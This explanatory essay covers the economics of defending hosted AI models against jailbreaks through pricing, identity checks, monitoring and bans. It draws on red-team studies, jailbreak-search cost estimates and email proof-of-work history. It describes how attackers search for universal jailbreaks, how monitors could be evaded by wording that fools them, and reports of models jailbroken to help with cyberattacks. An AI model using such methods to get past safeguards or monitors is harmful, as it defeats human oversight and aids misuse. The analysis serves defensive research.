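# Raising attacker costs as a defense against AI jailbreaks: pricing, identity checks and friction

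## Jailbreaks, automated misuse and the attacker's budget

Companies that host large AI models and sell access to them try to keep those models from helping with crimes and weapons. Customers who want that help can write a program that sends one reworded request after another until the model complies, then reuse whatever worked. Providers can defend against this by raising attackers' costs. They charge for requests, limit how fast requests may arrive, make accounts harder to open and ask customers who they are, hoping that misuse will take more money and effort than it is worth. Email services, banks and shops have long used such measures against spam, payment fraud and credential stuffing (automated login attempts with usernames and passwords stolen from other sites).

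### Access, tokens and safeguards

Most people reach a hosted model through a chat account, either free or by subscription. Software developers use an API key, a secret string that lets their programs send requests billed to their account. Businesses can also rent many of the same models through a cloud platform. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry alongside the company's own service.

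Developers usually pay by the token, the unit of text that a model processes. In English, a token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Input and output tokens have separate rates, and customers pay the output rate for the hidden tokens that a reasoning model generates before it answers. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, and the much smaller GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. A 1,000-token request with an answer of the same length costs about five cents on Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.06 cents on GPT-6 Luna.

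An AI model's safeguards are training that teaches it to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring. They don't always lead to a refusal. When Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic often has a less capable model answer it, and by default the company keeps data for 30 days to look for misuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that these safeguards are meant to withhold.

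A single lapse is of little use to someone with a long project. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies compared the more serious kind, the universal jailbreak, to a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information over many interactions. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The search cost is what an attacker spends to find a jailbreak that works reliably. Once found, the jailbreak is a piece of text that can be copied for free. The finder can attach it to the next thousand requests or post it where others will pick it up.

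Reuse has limits because providers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums. They mostly had to adapt these techniques before use, but the underlying method carried over to a new wording. After a prompt is patched, the next attacker therefore has to adapt it, which takes much less work than searching from scratch.

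### Repeated attempts

A model that refuses 99 times in 100 sounds safe, and for a person who asks once it nearly is. For a program that may ask without limit or penalty it is not. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of an attack that succeeds with probability p = 0.01 on each try. Over 90 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 60%. At the five cents per request computed above, they cost less than $5.

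The same researchers also sent 50 harmful requests, undisguised, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. They used an AI grader that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. It counted no answers as harmful when each request was sent once, but at least one for half of the requests when each was sent 100 times. Under a cruder test, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the figure was 100%, though some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant. The value of p depends heavily on what counts as success, and it is lower for an attacker who needs a correct answer than a benchmark may suggest.

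Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate how much repetition helps an attacker. Two examples come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. This is a different problem from jailbreaking, but the same arithmetic applies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, whereas independent attempts would give 38%. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), making 25 attempts at each of five tasks raised average success from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have made success almost certain.

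The likely reason is that targets differ. If half of all requests always succeed and half never do, the average success rate is 50% after one try and still 50% after a thousand. Applying the formula to an average over different targets therefore overstates how much repeated attempts help. The formula can also understate this, because it ignores that an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next try.

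It leaves out penalties too. Suppose that each failed try carries a probability q that the provider bans the account. The chance of success before the ban is then

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.05 this comes to about 17%, so an attacker would need six accounts on average for one success. Without the ban, the attacker could keep trying on one account until an attempt succeeded. Whether the ban hurts the attacker depends on how much six accounts cost.

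### Gain, cost and two kinds of misuse

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) argues that criminals who prey on ordinary internet users have finite gains and costs above zero, and must expect to come out ahead. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth G, a rational attacker continues only while G exceeds c/p, the average cost of one success. A defense can therefore work even if attacks remain possible, as long as it raises c/p above G.

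*TRACE* (2026), a paper on testing models over long conversations, scores defenses by how much they raise the expected cost of a successful jailbreak. It calculates that cost, with and without the defense, by dividing the average spend per target by the success rate. A safeguard that cuts the success rate from 50% to 1% at the same spend makes a successful jailbreak fifty times as expensive on average.

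Whether a given cost increase deters attackers depends on what they want to do with the model. Volume misuse, such as spam, phishing and fake accounts, is profitable only when repeated many times. If a phishing message earned its sender one cent on average, a hypothetical figure, a million messages would bring in $10,000. At OpenAI's token prices, with a 200-token request and 300 tokens of output per message, generating them would cost about $170 on GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra it would cost $17,000, and the campaign would lose money. Thin margins therefore make a sender sensitive to fractions of a cent. The cost of finding a jailbreak matters much less, because spending $1,000 on the search adds only a tenth of a cent to each message.

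Low-volume misuse needs only a few successful answers, such as help towards one serious attack. Three hundred long answers from GPT-6 Astra, at 1,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, cost about $33. At ten times the price they would cost $330, which will not stop anyone who is already planning an attack. Finding a working jailbreak may cost this person more than the answers do. Measured search costs differ more than a hundredfold between leading models. The risk of getting caught may also matter more to the attacker than the price of the answers.

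Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), made a related distinction between scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, and targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. The targeted attacker therefore has to find victims worth more than average. Language models weaken this distinction. Tailoring a message to its recipient used to take a person's time and now takes a few hundred tokens, which makes some targeted fraud scalable. A price per request counteracts this by restoring a cost for each victim.

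This reasoning assumes that attackers weigh expenses against revenue, which many do not. Timm and colleagues list lone actors who have used models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups that have used them in combat and daily operations, and states that have used them for cyberattacks. A person who attacks out of conviction expects no revenue and will accept a total loss, but is limited by savings, skill, time and fear of arrest. State-backed attackers can afford any token price. They can also hire their own experts, so a model is of much use to them only where it outperforms those experts or works far faster. Herley's argument does not apply to such cases and was not meant to, as Herley accepts that protection against every attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings.

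Even attackers who track their costs can go elsewhere instead of paying more, which is usually called displacement. In *Acting in Self-Defense*, an opinion piece on the cybercrime business, Williams reports that when the ransomware group LockBit vanished, many of its affiliates moved to newer brands. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts the same for AI. A person refused by one model will probably try several others, and the outcome depends on whether they first give up, draw attention or find a weak model.

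Providers have four main ways to make attacks harder, and each targets a different resource. Charging per token or per month takes the attacker's money. A rate limit, which caps the requests or tokens that one account or address may use in a given period, takes time. Account verification, such as a code sent to a phone number, makes accounts harder to get because each new one requires another number. A know-your-customer (KYC) check removes anonymity by establishing the legal identity of a person or organization before or during service. Many such schemes fail because attackers can trade one resource for another. A rate limit hardly slows an attacker who can buy a thousand accounts, and a KYC check does little to expose one who uses someone else's identity.

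### Monitoring and banning in place of robustness

A developer might be able to manage misuse by monitoring customers and banning the bad ones, even if no one knows how to build a model that reliably refuses. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made this argument in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were the current models. In its main example, bioterrorism, the developer would remove sensitive biology from the general model and offer it only through a separate service, where customers show a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several AI monitors would score every exchange, people would read the most suspicious ones, and the developer would permanently ban anyone caught and report them to the FBI.

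The post assumes that would-be bioterrorists who are not experts need hours of advice, spread over hundreds of queries or more. The plan relies on the developer needing to catch only one of those queries. Suppose human auditors can read 0.1% of all queries, and that this gives a 5% chance of catching any one harmful query from a competent adversary. By the same repeated-attempt formula as before, which now favors the defender, the chance of catching the person over 100 queries is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

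The result depends on the assumption that the attacker needs 100 queries. If 30 good answers were enough, the same monitors would catch the attacker 79% of the time, and if ten were enough, 40%. Redwood Research acknowledges this possibility in a footnote, but doubts that so few answers would help much and says this might be a crux. That doubt was easier to justify for GPT-4 than it is for models that can do days of skilled work from one instruction.

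Independence between queries also matters here, because an attacker who finds wording that deceives both the model and the monitors can send the hundredth query as safely as the first. According to the post, attackers will be banned before they get enough tries to find such wording. That holds if they cannot practice elsewhere, for example on a downloaded model, and if a ban is hard to undo, which is the reason for requiring a passport. The number of attackers matters too. If 200 attackers each have a 0.6% chance of slipping through, the developer should expect about one success. Redwood Research proposes shutting down the service or tightening the monitoring once more than three FBI investigations are open.

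The post treats large-scale cybercrime differently because hackers for hire already exist, and a model adds to the harm mostly by making their labor cheaper. It estimates that keeping harmful queries below 100,000 might be enough to hold damages under $100 million, so the monitors can miss far more. But hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming, so the checks would have to apply to the main service, where requiring a passport from every customer may be impractical. The fallback is to estimate the total damage and introduce KYC if it passes a threshold. None of these figures is a measurement, and the post calls for experiments to test whether the approach works.

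A reader commented under the post that a biology student with a legitimate project on viruses would sooner or later trip the monitors, get banned, and switch to a competitor with looser rules, perhaps even paying more. Developers would then have a commercial reason to overlook risks. The original plan reduces this problem somewhat because a person reviews the evidence before any ban, but the incentive is real. Rerouting requests to another model gives providers a milder option than a ban. On Claude Fable 5.2, the student would often get an answer from a weaker model and could apply to a verification program for fuller access. Anthropic has also already adjusted an earlier model's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms.

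Leniency helps the attacker as well as the student. Redwood Research also considered rerouting, and noted that it lets people keep experimenting against the service. If a failed attempt only leads to a weaker answer, q in the formula above is zero and the attacker pays only for tokens.

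## Estimating what an attacker pays now

An attacker's token bill depends on how many attempts the search takes. In July 2026, FAR.AI published an estimate of that bill for the then-latest models from four developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

### FAR.AI's test

Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500 by hand. Every candidate was a fixed template into which any harmful request could be inserted. The team left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. These do better against strong models but need an expensive search of their own.

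The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful aim. Repeating an undisguised request rarely worked. In chemistry and explosives, nearly every such request failed on every model, even after ten tries.

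An AI grader scored each answer on how fully it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained, and an answer had to pass on all three. Testing every candidate jailbreak on every request and model would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team used three stages. They first tested each candidate on eight requests per domain and kept it in the domains where it succeeded on at least four. The second stage used 24 new requests per domain and again required success on at least half. The remaining candidates were tested on all 72 requests and had to succeed on at least 54, the 75% that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak.

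Random search found 63 candidates that were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's smaller set yielded 385 and 231, respectively. An attacker drawing at random would need about 16 candidates per success on Grok 4.5 and 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the red-teamer needed one or two. The red-teamer's skill mostly made the search more efficient and did not uncover new kinds of weakness, since expert and random candidates succeeded in the same domains. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

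Biology was the best-defended domain. No random candidate was universal there on any of the four models. Ten of the red-teamer's candidates were universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker in the other four domains. A developer can evidently harden one domain without hardening the others.

Some biological jailbreaks may also have gone undetected because of grading errors. When members of the FAR.AI team labeled 600 answers, they found that the grader had missed 24% of the successes overall and 33% in biology. It rarely counted a failure as a success. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a candidate that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The miss rate can't be that uniform, since ten candidates did pass on Grok 4.3. Still, finding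 no jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the grader missed 11% of successes.

### From test results to dollars

The simplest price estimate is the total spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By this measure, random search cost $58 per jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* leads with these averages and also gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. It describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, which does not match the technical report. There, a jailbreak has to meet the threshold in only one domain, and no candidate from random search met it in biology.

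An average of this kind makes a search look too cheap when many of the jailbreaks are near-copies of each other. Ten versions of one trick are a single weakness, and a searcher who misses the trick misses all ten. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would expect to spend before finding a first universal jailbreak. Their formula is roughly

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × duplicate correction.

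The hypothetical attacker takes candidates in random order and tries each on eight requests. If fewer than four work, the attacker drops it. This screen is cheap and selective: a candidate that works 10% of the time passes about once in 200 screenings, while one that works 90% of the time almost always passes. The attacker then confirms each survivor on a total of 103 requests and stops at the first that succeeds on at least 75%. If s is the share of candidates that pass the screen, the average number of attempts per candidate is

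8 + s(103 − 8).

The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest sample that can distinguish a jailbreak with an 85% success rate from one with a 75% rate, given a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger. The figure applies to the imagined attacker, since FAR.AI's own final stage had only 72 requests per domain.

The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both tests. The duplicate correction equals 1 when the successful candidates have no building blocks in common and grows as they share more.

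Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt costs five cents, 5% of candidates pass the screen, one candidate in 100 is universal, and the duplicate correction is 2. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per candidate on average, which costs 64 cents. A hundred candidates cost $64, and the correction doubles this to about $128. Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts on every candidate and pay about $1,030 after the same correction.

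Timm and colleagues' estimates for an attacker who screens are as follows.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

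Where jailbreaks exist, an attacker who skipped the screen would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. For cyber on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, the cost would be $6,200 instead of $581. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but among its most expensive here, at $206, probably because many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar.

The dollar amounts depend on how many requests the attacker uses for screening and confirmation. Cutting the screen from eight requests to three lowers the median cost across domains from $164 to $122 on Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $285 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raising it to 30 requests increases the medians to $323 and $979. The cost changes roughly in proportion to the size of the confirmation test, so an attacker who settles for about 20 confirming attempts would pay a fraction of the listed price. The ranking of the models is more reliable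 than any one price, because it stayed the same in every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

### Lower bounds and missing costs

The entries of "more than $14,200" are lower bounds. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn candidates works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all such combinations work, because a higher share would probably have produced at least one success. An attacker would then have to try more than 300 candidates on average to find one that works. The report converts this kind of limit into dollars. The true cost could be slightly or far above $14,200, and there may be no universal jailbreak among these combinations.

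The same figure appears wherever the team found nothing, even though token prices differ across the four models. It therefore reflects the extent of the testing and can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, or either of them against Grok 4.5 in biology.

The bound also covers only attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber requests. Neither case contradicts FAR.AI's results, since a different method can find jailbreaks that random combination misses.

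Even the finite prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took a team to collect, adapt and automate, so they don't show what a newcomer would pay. The formula counts the target model's tokens at list price. It leaves out wages, the accounts needed to send the requests, and any bans, all of which would raise the cost. Expertise would lower the cost, as the red-teamer's results show. A lower reasoning setting might too, since models are generally easier to jailbreak when they reason less and FAR.AI ran most of its tests at or near the highest setting.

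### Expert hours

Labor can be measured by timing skilled people. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, red-teamers at the country's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, an increase of about 40 times. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the talk from December 2025, Davies of AISI said the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Biology was again better protected, with jailbreaks taking five hours, compared with ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

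At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, ten minutes cost $17 and seven hours cost $700. Both are far below FAR.AI's bound of $14,200, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because a human expert learns from each refusal and FAR.AI's hypothetical attacker does not. The AI models tested also differ, and Timm and colleagues judge the latest safeguards of the strongest developers to be much more robust than those of 2025. Few people have the skills of AISI's red-teamers, so most attackers would need more time or have to pay a higher wage. Even so, AISI eventually found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

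A search for a jailbreak can be more visible to the provider than the money and hours spent on it suggest. AISI reports an automated attack on one strong set of filters that cost about $330 but took 660,000 queries, each of which gave the provider a chance to notice the attack.

### Success within a fixed number of calls

One reason to count calls to the target model instead of dollars is that the provider can see those calls. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 attacks by the share of harmful requests on which each succeeded within a fixed number of target calls. They separately counted each attack's calls to a helper model that wrote or revised prompts. They argue that target calls are the scarcer resource because repeated hostile requests run into rate limits and account suspensions. A provider can charge for, limit and monitor target calls, but it has no control over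 a helper model on the attacker's own computer.

The best attack depended on the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), one attack had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for another. By 100 calls, the first attack had reached 91.5% and the second 96.0%. A cap on requests may therefore change which attack people use as well as how often it works, and a provider that tests only against the attack that works best at 100 calls could be preparing for the wrong one.

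Applied to target calls, the cost measure from *TRACE* gives the average number of calls per success. On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the most efficient of the eight attacks that search by repeated calls needed about 4 calls per success, and the least efficient needed about 590. At one cent per call, a success would cost about four cents with the most efficient attack and $5.90 with the least efficient. The most efficient attack saved target calls partly by using its helper model heavily, and the provider can neither see nor bill for that work.

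He and colleagues then combined cheap techniques into their own attack. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls to the model, with an average of about seven helper calls per request. These were successes on individual requests, not universal jailbreaks.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) adjusts the success rate for the number of calls an attack used. An immediate success scores 1. A later success loses points in proportion to the square of the share of the call budget it used, so one that used the whole budget scores 0.8. On three small, older open-weight models, this scoring lowered one attack's success rate by 7 to 8.7 percentage points and another's by 3.4 to 12.

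The size of the penalty is not based on any measured risk. If the penalty represents the chance of a ban, a 20% deduction after 20 calls implies a ban risk of about 1.2% per additional call, while the same deduction after 250 calls implies less than 0.1%. A provider would have to replace the fixed penalty with its own detection rate before using such a score to estimate what attackers pay.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against the newest models. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse on GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. If an attempt cost six cents, a 2.9% success rate would mean about $2 per success on a single request.

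Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public contests to break them. Across 26 models, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the rest averaged 133 successes each. An average price per success therefore describes hardly any of them, because most would have spent time and found nothing, while a skilled minority needed little effort for each further success.

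### Whether jailbroken answers are still useful

All these prices were calculated as if every compliant answer were useful. But a jailbreak may make a model less capable, so that it agrees to help and then gets the answer wrong. Nikolić and colleagues called this loss the jailbreak tax in a 2025 paper. A large jailbreak tax would protect against misuse even when safeguards failed, especially by attackers who don't know enough to spot mistakes.

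FAR.AI's graders judged whether an answer was specific, relevant and complete enough to act on, but nobody tested whether it was correct. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found a loss of capability, but they cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, including outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty program and staff of the British and American government institutes. Earlier studies had relied mainly on attacks from academic papers. The choice of jailbreaks matters because a clumsy one can garble the question or the answer, and someone who attacks real products has reason to discard it.

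The newer result is the safer basis for estimating costs because its models and attacks are closer to what a serious attacker would use today. The jailbreak tax protects providers less as models improve, so relying on it is risky. Where some loss of accuracy remains, an attacker needs more requests to get each usable answer, and one who cannot recognize a wrong answer also has to pay someone who can.

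### The attacker's ledger

Search cost is only part of the bill. An attacker who has a working jailbreak still pays for each request and must replace accounts as the provider bans them. A simple ledger adds these up:

cost per useful output = F/N + q·p + (q/L)·A.

F is the search cost, and N is the number of useful outputs obtained before the provider patches the jailbreak. Each output takes q requests at a price of p each. L is the account lifetime, the number of requests an abusive account makes before it is banned. A is the replacement cost, the price of a new usable account. Here p and q no longer stand for probabilities, as they did earlier.

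This worked example uses F = $393, the median search cost on Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's estimates. The other inputs are illustrative: one request per output, one cent per request, and a ban after 500 requests. The table compares a ten-cent account with a $30 account, for both a large campaign and a small project.

| Outputs before a patch | Price of an account | Search | Requests | Accounts | Cost per output |
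|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.10 | 0.4¢ | 1¢ | 0.02¢ | 1.4¢ |
| 100,000 | $30 | 0.4¢ | 1¢ | 6¢ | 7.4¢ |
| 100 | $0.10 | $3.93 | 1¢ | 0.02¢ | $3.94 |
| 100 | $30 | $3.93 | 1¢ | 6¢ | $4.00 |

Whether high-volume misuse is profitable depends on the price of an account. A fraudster who earns five cents per message makes a profit with ten-cent accounts, when each output costs 1.4 cents, but a loss with $30 accounts, when each costs 7.4 cents. Bans add little to the attacker's costs when accounts are cheap. If the provider caught abusers after 50 requests instead of 500, the cost per output would rise from 1.4 to only 1.6 cents with ten-cent accounts, but from 7.4 to 61 cents with $30 accounts. An account adds its replacement cost divided by the number of requests it lasts, so faster detection and more expensive accounts multiply each other's effect.

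Token and account costs both rise in proportion to q, the number of requests per output. If filters or a remaining jailbreak tax made half of all answers useless, q would double to 2, and with $30 accounts the cost per output would rise from 7.4 to 14.4 cents.

Stronger safeguards can deter volume misuse too, depending on how long a jailbreak lasts. At a search cost of $14,200, the lowest that FAR.AI's bound allows, 100,000 outputs cost 15 cents each even with ten-cent accounts. Over ten million outputs, the search would add only 0.14 cents to each. Patching also raises the search cost per output, because it limits how many outputs a jailbreak produces. If the provider closed the $393 jailbreak after 10,000 outputs instead of 100,000, the total cost per output would rise from 1.4 to about 5 cents, even if account prices stayed the same. With $30 accounts, search costs more than accounts up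 to about 6,500 outputs, and accounts cost more beyond that.

For low-volume misuse, the total cost is more informative than the cost per output. An attacker who wants 100 answers would use only a fifth of an account but must buy a whole one, so they pay about $394 with a ten-cent account and $424 with a $30 account. The extra $30 will hardly matter to someone prepared to spend $394. Seven hours of expert labor at $100 an hour would add $700, and moving from Gemini 3.1 Pro to a model at FAR.AI's bound would add at least $13,800. More expensive accounts could matter more during the search if the provider bans accounts for failed attempts, a cost the $393 does not include.

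This protection works only if the attacker has to do the search. N counts everyone's outputs, so if a thousand people each use a jailbreak for 100 answers, the search cost is less than half a cent per answer. Someone who copies the jailbreak from a forum pays nothing for the search and gets 100 answers for $1.10 with a ten-cent account. High search costs therefore stop such people only if the finder keeps the jailbreak private or the provider patches it before they can use it.

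## Pricing queries

The price of a request is the attacker cost that a provider sets directly. To deter high-volume misuse without losing honest customers, the price has to be higher than what an abuser earns from a request and lower than what an honest customer will pay. No such price exists for low-volume misuse. A provider would have to charge everyone, including honest customers, about $47 per answer before someone who needs 300 answers paid $14,200, the lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak search for the best-defended models.

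### Postage for email

Email engineers looked for a workable charge long before AI providers did. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that, instead of charging money, email systems should require the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. The recipient's computer could check the solution almost instantly. The puzzles would take little computing time for someone sending a few dozen messages a day, but too much for someone sending millions. Such schemes became known as proof of work.

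Adam Back independently devised a similar scheme in 1997 and described it in *Hashcash* (2002). It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the date and a number together, changing the number until the hash begins with a required count of zeros. Each try has a 1 in 2^k chance of producing k zeros, so twenty zeros take about a million tries on average, and each further zero doubles the work. Checking a solution takes one hash. A spammer can't reuse a solution for a second recipient, because the address is part of the puzzle.

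In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated in two ways how hard the puzzle should be. They first imagined a spammer who buys computers. With electricity and an internet connection included, a $500 PC that lasts a thousand days costs about $1 a day. If the spammer runs 100 of them and wants a profit of $100 a day, each machine has to bring in $2 a day.

At the time, spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per message. Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to its earlier high of 0.1 cents if puzzles made spam scarcer. Press reports suggested that about one message in 33,000 led to a sale, so at that price an advertiser would pay $33 per sale, less than the $50 a mortgage lead was worth. At 0.1 cents per message, a machine would earn its $2 a day by sending 2,000 messages. Keeping it below 2,000 would require each puzzle to take more than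 43 seconds (86,400 seconds in a day divided by 2,000).

If puzzles limited the fastest machines to 2,000 messages a day, the slowest could send only about 500. Even puzzles designed to narrow the difference left the fastest machines four times as fast as the slowest, and spammers would buy fast machines while honest senders would use whatever they had. An average honest sender's computer sent about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so the limit for a slow machine would be roughly eight times the average.

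The second calculation assumed that spammers hijack other people's computers and pay nothing for them. Spammers were sending about 47 billion messages a day. If they controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate mail would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. The puzzle for each message would then have to take 346 seconds, and honest senders could send only about four times the average number of messages.

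Laurie and Clayton then checked these limits against the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. On a typical day, 0.6% of customers sent more than eight times the average and 1.6% sent more than four times. Hourly limits would have affected more customers, because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles around the clock, while many people switch on their computer shortly before they send their mail. Spread over 24 hours, the limits came to 83 and 11 messages an hour. These would have held up 5% and 13% of legitimate users, so no single puzzle difficulty would have stopped spammers without also delaying honest senders.

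### What a spam message earned

Laurie and Clayton had to rely on press reports for the response rate. In 2008, researchers measured it by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran some of the machines that relayed commands within the network, and replaced the links in the outgoing spam with links to a copy of the advertised pharmacy site. When a visitor tried to pay, the site showed an error message and the researchers counted a sale.

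Over 26 days, Storm's machines tried to send 347.6 million of these messages. About 83 million reached a mail server, 10,522 led to a visit, and 28 led to a sale. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or

$2,731.88 / 347.6 million = 0.0008 cents per message.

Revenue was about $8 per million messages. If the pharmacy kept half, as the researchers assumed, the spammer would break even at a sending cost of $4 per million. Hired spammers charged just under $80 per million, so the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam themselves. The estimate rests on 28 sales in one campaign, and the researchers warned against applying their conversion rates elsewhere.

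Even so, their figures change Laurie and Clayton's first calculation a great deal. The measured sales rate was about 370 times lower than the one they had assumed. At $8 per million messages, a machine that costs $1 a day has to send about 127,000 messages a day to pay for itself. A 0.7-second puzzle for each message would have kept it from sending that many, and would have taken an average honest sender 42 seconds of computing a day. But Storm's operators used hijacked computers they did not pay for, so the puzzle would have cost them almost nothing. Charging money would have worked better in theory, but hijacked computers also give access to their owners' accounts.

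CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, reports that Dwork came to agree that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable. Others tried requiring more work from some senders than from the rest. Adam Back replied to Laurie and Clayton that he was using Hashcash to keep spam filters from blocking legitimate mail, without requiring it of anyone. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that such hybrids might change the calculation, but warned that they brought many complications.

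Another proposal, also described by CircleID, gave each computer a reputation, because a machine that suddenly starts sending mail is spamming more than 95% of the time. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes setting puzzles only for messages that a spam filter already suspects. A surcharge on suspicious AI requests follows the same idea.

### Prices and phishing domains

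The best field evidence on monetary prices comes from domain names. Phishers constantly need new ones because blocklists and registrars (the companies that sell domain names) quickly disable those in use. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, funded a study of where phishers buy them.

In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) started from 534,000 phishing links that three security feeds had reported between August 2023 and January 2024. Many such links lead to hacked legitimate websites. To isolate domains that phishers had registered themselves, the researchers kept only those that were less than 90 days old when reported and were disabled within a month of the report. They had matching price data for 14,474 of these domains, from 31 registrars and 165 domain endings such as .com and .top.

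Their first statistical model estimated the number of malicious domains for each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending (such as .com). With the other features held constant, a $1 lower price was associated with 6.6% more malicious domains, and a $1 discount with 49% more. Registrars that let customers open accounts or register domains through an API had 401% more, or about five times as many. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that a $10 price increase would cut malicious registrations almost in half, and that offering an API would increase them as much as a price cut of about $25.

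The study's abstract attributes the 49% to registration fees in general, but in the model that figure is for discounts. A buyer who cared only about the final bill would not respond seven times as strongly to a discount as to a lower price, so the discount figure probably reflects other differences between registrars that run promotions and those that don't.

A second model compared the malicious domains with about 15,400 benign ones. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by 1.3%, but price had no significant effect, apparently because low prices attract honest buyers too. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) reports that phishing domains cost $4.71 on average and benign ones $8.62. Unlike the second model, these averages don't adjust for differences between registrars and domain endings, so they can't show that a price increase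 would drive away phishers more than other customers.

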